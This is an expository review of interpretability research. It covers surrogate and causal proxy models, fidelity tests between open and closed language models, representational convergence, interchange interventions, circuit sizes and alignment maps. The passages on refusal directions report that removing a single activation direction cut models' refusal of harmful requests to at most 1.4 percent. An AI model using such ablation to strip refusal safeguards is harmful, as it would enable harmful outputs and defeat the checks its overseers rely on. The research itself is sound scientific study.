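Even a good explanation may not help people make decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two experiments on AI-assisted decisions. All three kinds of explanation helped people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. For judging the sentiment of texts, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, and they did not help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that explanations can be faithful but impossible for people to use, or appealing but only loosely connected to what the model did.

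### Looking for causes in a model's predictions

Some methods try to separate the features that affect an output from those that merely accompany it. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, label each image with features that people recognize, such as wing shape, and record the original model's prediction. The FCI algorithm then tests which features and predictions remain correlated when others are held constant, and draws a graph from the results. An arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature is a cause, a two-headed arrow means the two share an unmeasured cause, and a circle in place of an arrow's tail means FCI could not determine which of these holds.

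The team tested this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The correct label was usually 1 if the image had a vertical bar or a circle. Rectangles had no effect on the label but were more common in images with circles. The team trained a network on the images, then left circles out of the features they gave to FCI. The resulting graph correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's prediction, and it joined rectangles to the prediction with a two-headed arrow, a sign that a relevant feature was missing.

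Sani and colleagues checked this graph against the rule that generated the labels. But a trained network can rely on a shape that has no effect on the correct label, so erasing rectangles from the images and rerunning the network would be a more direct test.

For a network that classified birds, the possible causes found most consistently across 50 resampled datasets included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. LIME highlighted regions of the bird but didn't show whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered. The causal graph is more specific, but it depends on the choice of labels and on the assumption that no two causal effects cancel exactly. Sani and colleagues call it an "intentionally coarse approximation" of the prediction process.

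### Training on the effects of changes

If an analyst wants to know how the original responds to changes, the obvious remedy is to train the surrogate on changes. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this with CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. It starts from 2,299 reviews, which people edited to change one concept at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance), for 15,089 texts in all. The originals were language models that predicted a review's star rating. The effect of a change is

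effect = N(edited review) − N(unedited review)

where N gives the original's scores for one to five stars.

A causal proxy model P is trained to reproduce N's output on an ordinary review. At the same time, it is trained to take the same review plus a marker such as "service becomes negative" and reproduce N's output on the edited version, which P never sees. After training, P can estimate how such a change would affect N's output on a new review, without needing an edited version.

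The benchmark measures the distance between the estimated and actual effects. If the five scores actually change by (0.3, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.3) and the estimate is (0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1), the error is √0.10, or about 0.32. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the average error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Human edits are expensive, so the team also tried pairing each review with a different real review that differed in the chosen concept and matched on the others. That raised the error to 0.63, which was still lower than the error of the earlier methods.

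The improvement came from the training objective more than from the extra texts. Another kind of surrogate had an error of 0.73 even with the human edits added to its data. The team also got good results without a surrogate by having GPT-3 write the edited review and running the original model on it. When GPT-3 was given human edits as examples, this method was generally only slightly worse than the best proxy. An analyst who can still query the original model may prefer this method, because the result depends on the quality of the edit and not on a second model's fidelity.

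Wu and colleagues also built a version of the proxy that reserves part of its internal state for each concept. They replaced the reserved part with its value from another review instead of adding a marker. This technique is called an interchange intervention. In one review, the part for noise responded most to "loud", and the part for service responded to "friendly" and "waiter". The original model showed no such division at the corresponding places, so the training had created it, even though the proxy started with the original's weights.

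The two versions had the same error on BERT, 0.45, although only one had reserved parts. Both support the claim that changing the service described in a review changes BERT's rating by about the estimated amount, but neither is evidence that BERT has a component for service.

### Lockdowns in an epidemic simulator

In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues tested the same idea on a disease simulator rather than an AI model. The simulator spreads a disease over a grid of people, each susceptible, infected or recovered. Each infected neighbor passes on the disease with probability α, so a susceptible person with k infected neighbors catches it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. A lockdown sets α to zero for a few steps. The surrogates track only the total number of people in each state and run about three times faster.

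To train a surrogate for interventions, the team minimized

error = average over ι of D( τ(simulator under ι) ‖ surrogate under ω(ι) )

Here ι is an intervention on the simulator and ω(ι) is the corresponding one on the surrogate. τ converts the grid into totals, and D is the KL divergence. The team trained each surrogate once on runs with and without lockdowns, and once only on runs without them. They then measured the squared error on new runs, with these medians over five repeats:

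| Surrogate | Test with lockdowns: trained without / with them | Test without lockdowns: trained without / with them |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 4.94 / 0.348 | 0.295 / 0.413 |
| Epidemic equations plus recurrent network | 1.85 / 0.335 | 0.252 / 0.359 |
| Epidemic equations only | 2.24 / 0.815 | 0.436 / 1.84 |

Surrogates trained without lockdowns were the most accurate on runs without lockdowns, so a fidelity test on those runs would have favored the wrong surrogate for judging policy. In the simulator, any lockdown reduced infections. One surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, and in one of five repeats the recurrent network ranked no lockdown as the best policy. Training with lockdowns made surrogates less accurate on runs without them. Dyer and colleagues call this loss minor, which is fair for the surrogates with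 a recurrent network, but the error of the surrogate that used only the equations rose fourfold.

Training on interventions also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate for each one, because the error is averaged over them. Interventions absent from training, such as vaccinating every second person on the grid, would need to be tested separately.

A lockdown changes one of the simulator's own settings, so these surrogates support conclusions about how that setting affects the totals. But they have no grid and can't show who infected whom. The recurrent network and the version that adds epidemic equations predict the effects of lockdowns almost equally well but calculate them differently, so their similar accuracy doesn't favor either as an account of what happens inside the simulator.

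## Using an open model to explain a closed one

The lockdown team could test its surrogates because it could rerun the simulator under any intervention. With a closed language model, an analyst can change only the input, and most people have only this kind of access to the strongest models. Someone who wants to know why GPT-4o gave an answer may therefore study the internals of an open model that gives the same answer, and report the result as a fact about GPT-4o.

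The open model has a complete mechanism of its own, unlike the weights that LIME fits, and that mechanism would look just as convincing if GPT-4o worked differently. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recommend testing a surrogate at the level the conclusion describes.

### Four levels of fidelity

The method starts from questions with two possible answers. In symbols, the log-odds for a prompt x and the attribution of sentence i are

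ℓ(x) = ln P(yes | x) − ln P(no | x)

aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

A prompt with eight sentences takes nine runs. Fidelity at each level is r², the squared correlation between two lists of numbers, one from the surrogate (S) and one from the original (O):

| Level | Fidelity | Numbers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_O) | log-odds for each prompt |
| Attribution | r²(a_S, a_O) | effect of each deletion |
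| Mechanistic | r²(m_S, m_O) | an internal signal m, such as the attention each sentence receives |
| Cross-level | r²(m_S, a_O) | the surrogate's internal signal and the original's attributions |

Prediction and attribution fidelity need only log-probabilities, so an analyst can measure them on a closed original model. Cross-level fidelity also needs the surrogate's internals, and mechanistic fidelity needs the internals of both models.

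An r² of 1 means a straight line converts one list into the other exactly. Because r² ignores differences of scale, it is useful here, where GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1-8B stay below 10. But r² also ignores sign, so a surrogate whose attributions were exactly the negatives of the closed model's would score 1. Reporting the unsquared correlation as well would reveal the difference in sign.

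Suppose an original model and its surrogate can answer only yes or no, and both give yes a probability of 0.90. The log-odds of yes are then ln 9, or about 2.20, for both. Deleting one sentence from the input lowers the probability of yes to 0.60 in the original and 0.88 in the surrogate. The log-odds fall to 0.41 and 1.99, so the sentence's attribution, measured as the drop in log-odds, is about 1.79 in the original and 0.20 in the surrogate. Both models still answer yes, but an analyst who looked only at the surrogate would dismiss a sentence that the original relied on heavily.

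### Eleven models on reading questions

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four versions of Llama, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five locally and queried the other six through APIs, including three large Llama models whose weights are public. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They also used ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (which of two options fills a blank) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions).

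The medians over pairs of models on BoolQ were:

| Agreement (r²) | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| One model's average attention with another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Attribution fidelity fell just as far among the open models, whose outputs do not vary between runs, so noise does not explain the low figure for single words. On WinoGrande, agreement was lower for both predictions (0.224) and attributions (0.152).

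The team estimated how high and how low the agreement of 0.451 could have been. They ran every model five times and found that random variation would still have allowed an agreement of at least 0.913 for any pair. For the lower bound, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, from prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left an agreement of 0.175, because deleting the question itself moved both models away from their answers. For passage sentences alone, the real agreement was 0.404, and shuffling reduced it to 0.017. The models' attributions therefore agree to some extent about what the sentences contribute.

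The models attended to much the same sentences, which people sometimes take as a sign that two models are doing the same thing. But this similarity was almost no help in predicting attributions. Attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence favors true or false. Average attention better predicted the size of attributions, ignoring their sign, with an r² of 0.20. Part of that came from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large attribution.

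The last step of a language model shows how two models can react equally strongly to a deletion and still have different attributions. For single-token answers, the log-odds are the product of the final hidden vector z, after scaling, and a fixed vector v, the output weights for "true" minus those for "false". If a deletion changes z by Δz, the attribution is

a = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. With v = (1, 0), changes of (3, 4) and (0, 5) both have length 5, but their attributions are 3 and 0. Among the open models, agreement was 0.843 on the length of the change and only 0.201 on its alignment with v.

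Much of the agreement on length came from deleting parts of the instructions, which changed every model's hidden vector greatly. For passage sentences, the agreement was 0.599. For those sentences, the length of the change in one open model's hidden vector also predicted the size of another model's attributions, with an r² of 0.425. An open model's internals can therefore help an analyst guess which sentences matter to a closed model, but they are less useful for guessing which answer those sentences favor.

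### Agreement within each answer

In an earlier abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring mechanistic findings to closed models. The abstract of their November 2026 revision omits this statement and adds the qualification that part of the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity comes from pooling questions with different answers.

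Suppose two models give log-odds of 4 or 6 to every question whose answer is true and −4 or −6 to every question whose answer is false, with all combinations equally common. Among the true questions, one model's log-odds don't help predict the other's, so r² is 0, and the same holds among the false questions. But across all the questions, r² is 0.92, because both models get the answers right. This effect doesn't raise the agreement between the models' attributions, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes the constant difference between true and false questions.

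The team therefore recalculated both measures within each answer:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Whether prediction fidelity is higher than attribution fidelity therefore depends on the questions included, so it is misleading to say without qualification that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Attribution fidelity changes much less, and in every row about half the variation in one model's attributions remains unexplained by the other's. That matters more to an analyst than the comparison with predictions. Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since it ranked the 55 pairs of models in nearly the same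 order as attribution fidelity did (rank correlation 0.94).

Attribution fidelity also depends on what the experimenter changes. For 400 ANLI questions, the team replaced the instructions instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still agreed closely on predictions under the new instructions (0.840), but they barely agreed on how far the new instructions shifted each prediction (0.095).

### Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o

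A surrogate can be good for some questions and poor for others. For each BoolQ question, Chlenski and colleagues calculated Qwen's support, which is the largest attribution of any passage sentence in favor of Qwen's own answer. This calculation doesn't require access to GPT-4o.

On the third of questions with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. A random choice would have matched 29 percent of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question, which requires no model, would have matched 63 percent of the time. On the remaining questions, the two models' most influential sentences matched 47 percent of the time.

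A model can be sure of an answer without relying on any single sentence, and Qwen's confidence did not help predict the match. Across six closed models, the median match was 57 percent on the questions where Qwen was most confident and 61 percent on the rest.

Qwen also did poorly at explaining mistakes it did not share. When a closed model answered a high-support question wrongly, their top sentences matched 66 to 80 percent of the time if Qwen made the same mistake, but only 40 to 49 percent of the time if Qwen answered correctly, depending on the closed model. This is a serious limitation, since a mistake is often the reason someone wants an explanation.

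The team could calculate these rates only because it had made the same deletions with the closed models. An analyst with access to log-probabilities can make those deletions for any particular question and doesn't need a surrogate. Qwen can save queries on similar questions once someone has checked it on a sample. It could also help when an interface returns no log-probabilities and estimating them by repeated sampling would take too many queries. A similar check of claims about GPT-4o's internals would require access that outsiders don't have.

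### What deleting sentences can miss

When two sentences both give the answer, each can have an attribution near zero, like the job and the guarantor at the bank that accepted either. Deleting sentences also fails to identify evidence that consists of something the passage leaves out. If a passage never mentions a prize, a model may answer "false" when asked whether someone won it, but no single sentence is responsible. The surrogate answered "true" to 82 to 86 percent of the high-support questions.

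Deleting text also produces odd inputs. It may remove the name that a later "she" refers to, or the question the model is supposed to answer. Two models might handle these prompts differently even if they process intact ones in the same way.

The method needs a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet apply to essays, conversations or code. Even on BoolQ, the closed models' interfaces returned only the 19 most probable tokens, and these sometimes didn't include "true" or "false". The team dropped those cases, where the closed model was most certain.

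The closed models in the study are also old by the field's standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 2025. The measurements used only the first token of each reply, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Providers also change models without renaming them. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. Analysts would need to recheck a validated surrogate from time to time.

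### The convergence hypothesis

The case for extending conclusions from an open model to a closed model's internals depends on evidence that different models represent the world in similar ways. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. If this is right, an open model's activations are evidence about those of any closed model of similar ability.

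*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wider models have more activations per input, which raises the score expected by chance. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its activations for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's for a caption about a bridge. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

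They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both models, which would be about 1 percent (10/1,023) by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise attributes conflicting results about convergence to researchers' different criteria for alignment.

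Two models could agree on neighbors and still use the information differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it to predict whether one model would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then applied it to another model. On average it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activation directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers.

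Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but make little use of it. This is weak evidence against shared mechanisms, because the probe barely beat guessing and a model can answer without using a signal of its own correctness. In their more informative control experiment, pairs of models with random weights had a higher average CKA than pairs of trained models (0.864 against 0.612), so a high raw score may reflect architecture rather than anything the models learned.

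### Moving directions between models

A stricter test is to take a finding that works in one model and try it in another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven open models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. One finding they tried in other models was a refusal direction, which is a model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average activations on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the activations makes many chat models refuse harmless requests.

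The team ran two models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other. They then sent the refusal direction through the map, added it to the receiving model, and calculated

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E is the share of harmless requests refused with the carried direction, with the receiving model's own direction, or with neither (E₀). If a model refuses none normally, 80 percent with its own direction and 43 percent with the carried one, the recovery is 43/80, or about 54 percent.

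The average was the same when the team fitted the map to ordinary questions on nine subjects. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests raised it to 102 percent. A map fitted only to mathematics problems recovered 2 percent, and random directions recovered at most 1 percent. Model size hardly mattered once the fit included these requests. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights worked on one with 70 billion.

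The prompts matter so much because the map preserves more of a direction when its training prompts vary more along it. The fitting method, ridge regression, uses a penalty λ to keep the map's weights small. If the training prompts vary by a total of s (a sum of squares) along one of their main axes, the map preserves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the direction's component along that axis. It preserves 90 percent when s = 9λ and nothing when s = 0. Mathematics problems vary very little in how harmful they are, so a map fitted to them loses most of the refusal direction.

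The 102 percent is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. A map fitted to harmful and harmless requests is trained to convert one model's activations on those requests into the other's. It will therefore convert the difference between the first model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests into something close to the second model's own difference, regardless of how either model uses that difference. The 54 percent is more informative because that map was trained without such requests. Ten of the eleven models also had a working refusal direction of their own, which is better evidence still because it doesn't depend on any map.

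Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between models using only neutral text and tested reading a concept separately from changing it. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance when moved between three models. Steering directions transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 cases, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Even within one model, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed it. Being able to read a concept the same way in two models therefore does not show that it plays the same causal role in both.

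Other attempts had mixed success. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that make a model reply in a particular language from one model to another. These directions worked well for some languages but not for others, and directions for following format instructions did worse. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Syed, in which directions mapped across model families changed behavior about as much as random directions did.

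Fitting any of these maps requires the activations of both models, so nobody outside the company can fit one to a closed model. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who has those activations could find the closed model's refusal direction without a surrogate. From their results, it is reasonable to guess that a closed chat model also has a refusal direction, but the results can't show where it is or confirm that it works. A similar guess about circuits, which they did not test, is riskier because equally accurate models can have different circuits.

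## Testing internal claims by intervention

A circuit is a small set of components that causally carries out a task. Testing a claim about a circuit requires intervening inside the model that the claim describes and comparing the result with what the proposed mechanism predicts.

### Copying a state from one run into another

The usual test is the interchange intervention. Suppose an analyst thinks that an addition program carries a 1 between columns and stores the carry in register R. The analyst then takes these steps:

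1. Run the program on a base input, 47+38, which gives 85.
2. Run it on a source input, 42+31, and record the value in R.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite R with the recorded value before the program uses it.
4. Work out what the proposed mechanism would return with that value.
5. Compare the prediction with what the program returns.

Adding 7 and 8 produces a carry of 1, while adding 2 and 1 produces a carry of 0. With the carry from the source input, the proposed mechanism would write 5, add 4 and 3, and return 75. If the program returns 75, the proposed mechanism passes the test. If R instead holds the last digit of the answer, the swap puts a 3 there and the program returns 83, which shows that the proposed mechanism is wrong.

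The outputs could match by chance on a single pair of inputs, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. The proportion of pairs on which they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Copying a value has an advantage over setting it to zero, because the system produces the copied value on at least one input. But the copied value may still combine with other states in a way that no input would produce.

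### Causal abstraction

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this test to define when an algorithm describes a network. The analyst first states an alignment, which maps each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if every interchange intervention on the algorithm gives the same output as the corresponding intervention on the network.

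A more general definition covers other interventions and compares whole states, not just outputs:

τ(network under ι) = algorithm under ω(ι)

The symbols have the same roles as in the epidemic simulator example, except that the network replaces the simulator and the algorithm replaces the surrogate. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating its state first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

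*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. A constructive causal abstraction does this by dividing the network's neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable and one for neurons that the algorithm ignores, and calculating each variable from its own group alone.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats interchange intervention accuracy as a matter of degree. An algorithm that correctly predicts the results of 92 percent of the sampled swaps is a good approximation of the network, at least for similar swaps.

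### Circuit sizes in equally accurate networks

He and colleagues used interchange interventions to measure how many components a circuit needs. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of six bits and keep track of whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy.

Suppose a network has read the base string 110, which has an even number of ones, and separately a source string 100, which has an odd number. The experimenter overwrites some of the network's six hidden units in the base run with their values from the source run, then lets the network read three more bits, 010. If the overwritten units carry the odd-or-even information, the network should answer "even", since 100010 has two ones. Without the swap, it would answer "odd", since 110010 has three. The result is more informative when fewer units are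 enough to change the answer, because overwriting all six turns the base run into the source run.

The team tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of base, source and continuation. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. They did the same with attention heads in language models, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The source prompt repeats the other name, so copying the relevant heads' outputs at the last word should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

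| Networks | Task accuracy | Circuit size at the 90 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | 100% | 2 units in ten, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads |
| Five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, differing only in random seed | 98.9–99.8% | 2 heads in each |
| Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, recalling capitals | at least 99.9% | 2 heads |
| Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion weights, recalling capitals | at least 99.9% | 3 heads in each |

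When the team raised the threshold to 95 percent, the models that differed only in random seed no longer all needed the same number of heads; some needed two and others three. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. A surrogate's circuit size can therefore differ from its original's even when the two share an architecture and a training recipe.

Differences in circuit size can overstate the differences between models. If the best pair of heads succeeds 89 percent of the time in one model and 91 percent in another, and the required success rate lies between the two, the circuit sizes are 3 and 2 although the models are nearly alike. He et al. call such thresholds edges and found that networks cross them during training. In one recurrent network, the circuit size fell from 4 to 3 while accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Reporting the success rate of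 the best set of each size would avoid giving too much importance to a difference of one in circuit size.

The tests also cover only the last step of the task. They show that certain heads carry the answer at the final word, but not how earlier layers detect the repeated name.

### Registered claims about larger models

He and colleagues then tested seven open chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, in 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they used a search to propose small sets of heads and a pilot experiment to estimate the sets' success rates. Before the main test, they registered claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90 percent of the time", for seven thresholds, and predicted how many interventions each would take. They then tested the claims on new prompts, using a rule under which they would assert a false claim at most 5 percent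 of the time.

Of 223 claims, 220 passed, each after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89 percent of them. The study shows that researchers can plan such a test in advance and confirm the result on fresh data. The high pass rate doesn't mean that published claims about circuits are usually right, because the team registered only claims that the pilot had already supported.

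Researchers often estimate a circuit's success rate on one batch of prompts and draw their conclusion directly from that estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

The team also tested refusal directions. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, removing a single direction from the activations lowered the refusal rate for those requests from 65–91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Confirming that some direction had this effect took only 120 to 200 interventions per model. This is stronger evidence than a direction carried over from another model would provide, because the team intervened in the model that the claim was about.

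### Why a minimum is harder to establish

The claims "some set of two heads is enough" and "no single head is enough" require different amounts of evidence. One example is enough to show that some set of k heads suffices, so once the search has found a promising set, the experimenter can use nearly all the interventions to test it and ignore the other sets.

The number of interventions needed then depends mainly on how far the set's success rate is above the threshold. By the formula ln(1/α)/D*, with α = 0.05, a set that succeeds 95 percent of the time needs at least about 180 interventions to confirm that its rate is above 90 percent. A set that succeeds 91 percent of the time needs about 5,200, roughly 29 times as many, because its rate is only one-fifth as far above the threshold.

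These models can have up to 10²⁶ sets of k or fewer heads, and a search through so many might find one that did well by luck. He et al. therefore count only the evidence they collect on new prompts after the search has proposed a set, because a lucky set will fail on those prompts.

To claim that no smaller set suffices, an experimenter must rule out every smaller set. Two failures are usually enough to rule out one set, because a set with a 90 percent success rate would fail twice in a row only 1 percent of the time. But a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs and more than six million sets of three. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

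The team established all 118 claims of this kind that it tested. In six of the 16 combinations, the result matched the size of a set already known to suffice, which determined the exact circuit size. Finding one sufficient set is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behavior, but someone who claims that the model *needs* three heads must also show that no smaller set suffices.

### Many explanations of one small network

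A set that passes may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every explanation they could for a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A system could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

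They first looked for circuits by running parts of the network in isolation, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions would confirm them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the test confirmed two different accounts of the same network.

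Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Under 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but going beyond four functions did not clearly reduce them further. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

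Many of these explanations don't conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare neurons could contain two copies of a gate, each of them sufficient. The claims that He and colleagues registered also allow for alternatives, since "some set of two heads is enough" remains true if ten sets are. Explanations that propose different algorithms conflict more seriously, because a claim that the network computes "a or b, but not both" excludes the alternative.

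Interventions can sometimes single out a location. In each of the five models that differed only in seed, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed the 90 percent threshold. But the test treated each head as a whole and didn't show what algorithm the pair carried out.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding more than one explanation of a network. People who want only to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. Choosing the explanation with the fewest components did not leave a single one in their experiments, and having one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states, with experiments to justify leaving out any component. They also accept that there may be no unique explanation, as in physics, where the Lagrangian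 and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics make identical predictions.

When two explanations pass the same tests but predict different results for some other intervention, the obvious next step is to try that intervention. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, an analyst seems to lose nothing by using either.

The team concedes that its networks are far simpler than language models, but argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why. That seems fair, especially since the number of explanations grew with network size in the range the team could search.

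### When the alignment does the computing

A network can spread a variable over many neurons, as the linear system did when it stored p + q and p − q. To swap p alone, an analyst has to convert these activations to p and q, replace p with its value from another run, and convert back. The conversion to p and q is called an alignment map. Researchers usually train this map until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, and they usually allow only linear maps.

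Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that it can then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
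3. Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Every input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and put that value where the swap will take place. After the swap, the inverse map can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score provides no evidence that the network does. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

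This also happened in practice when the team tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a similar task with two names. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. With a complicated map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 percent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm from the start.

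The most common reply is to restrict the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's accuracy much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem with Putnam and Searle's objection about relabeling a system's states. Restricting the map is one way to answer both. The paper also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

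But allowing only linear maps assumes something about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that assumption. The restriction also doesn't exclude every false alignment. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable an analyst is looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The network might still have a real feature for number, stored in a way that the map missed.

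Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model represents word order should work for any names. Analysts can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If that map is equally accurate, the score reflects the map's flexibility and not what the trained network learned.

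The problem of flexible maps doesn't affect the circuit tests by He and colleagues, because they copied the outputs of whole attention heads without training a map. But this meant they could find only variables that a few whole heads carry.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Transcoders carry a similar risk because they learn to match a layer's outputs but may compute them differently from the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained them on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. On measures of sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, the transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks a layer's activations into features.

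A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder describes how an MLP turns its input into its output. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, admits that he underappreciated how radical the change from describing activations to describing computation was. A poor description of activations may be hard to use, but a transcoder can be easy to read and accurate on typical inputs while describing a computation that the model never performs.

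Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. They traced how its features affected one another on a given prompt and drew the result as an attribution graph. An analyst needs further evidence to apply such a graph to the original model.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of how the two can differ. The original layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, which it calculates with two ReLU units per number:

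|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

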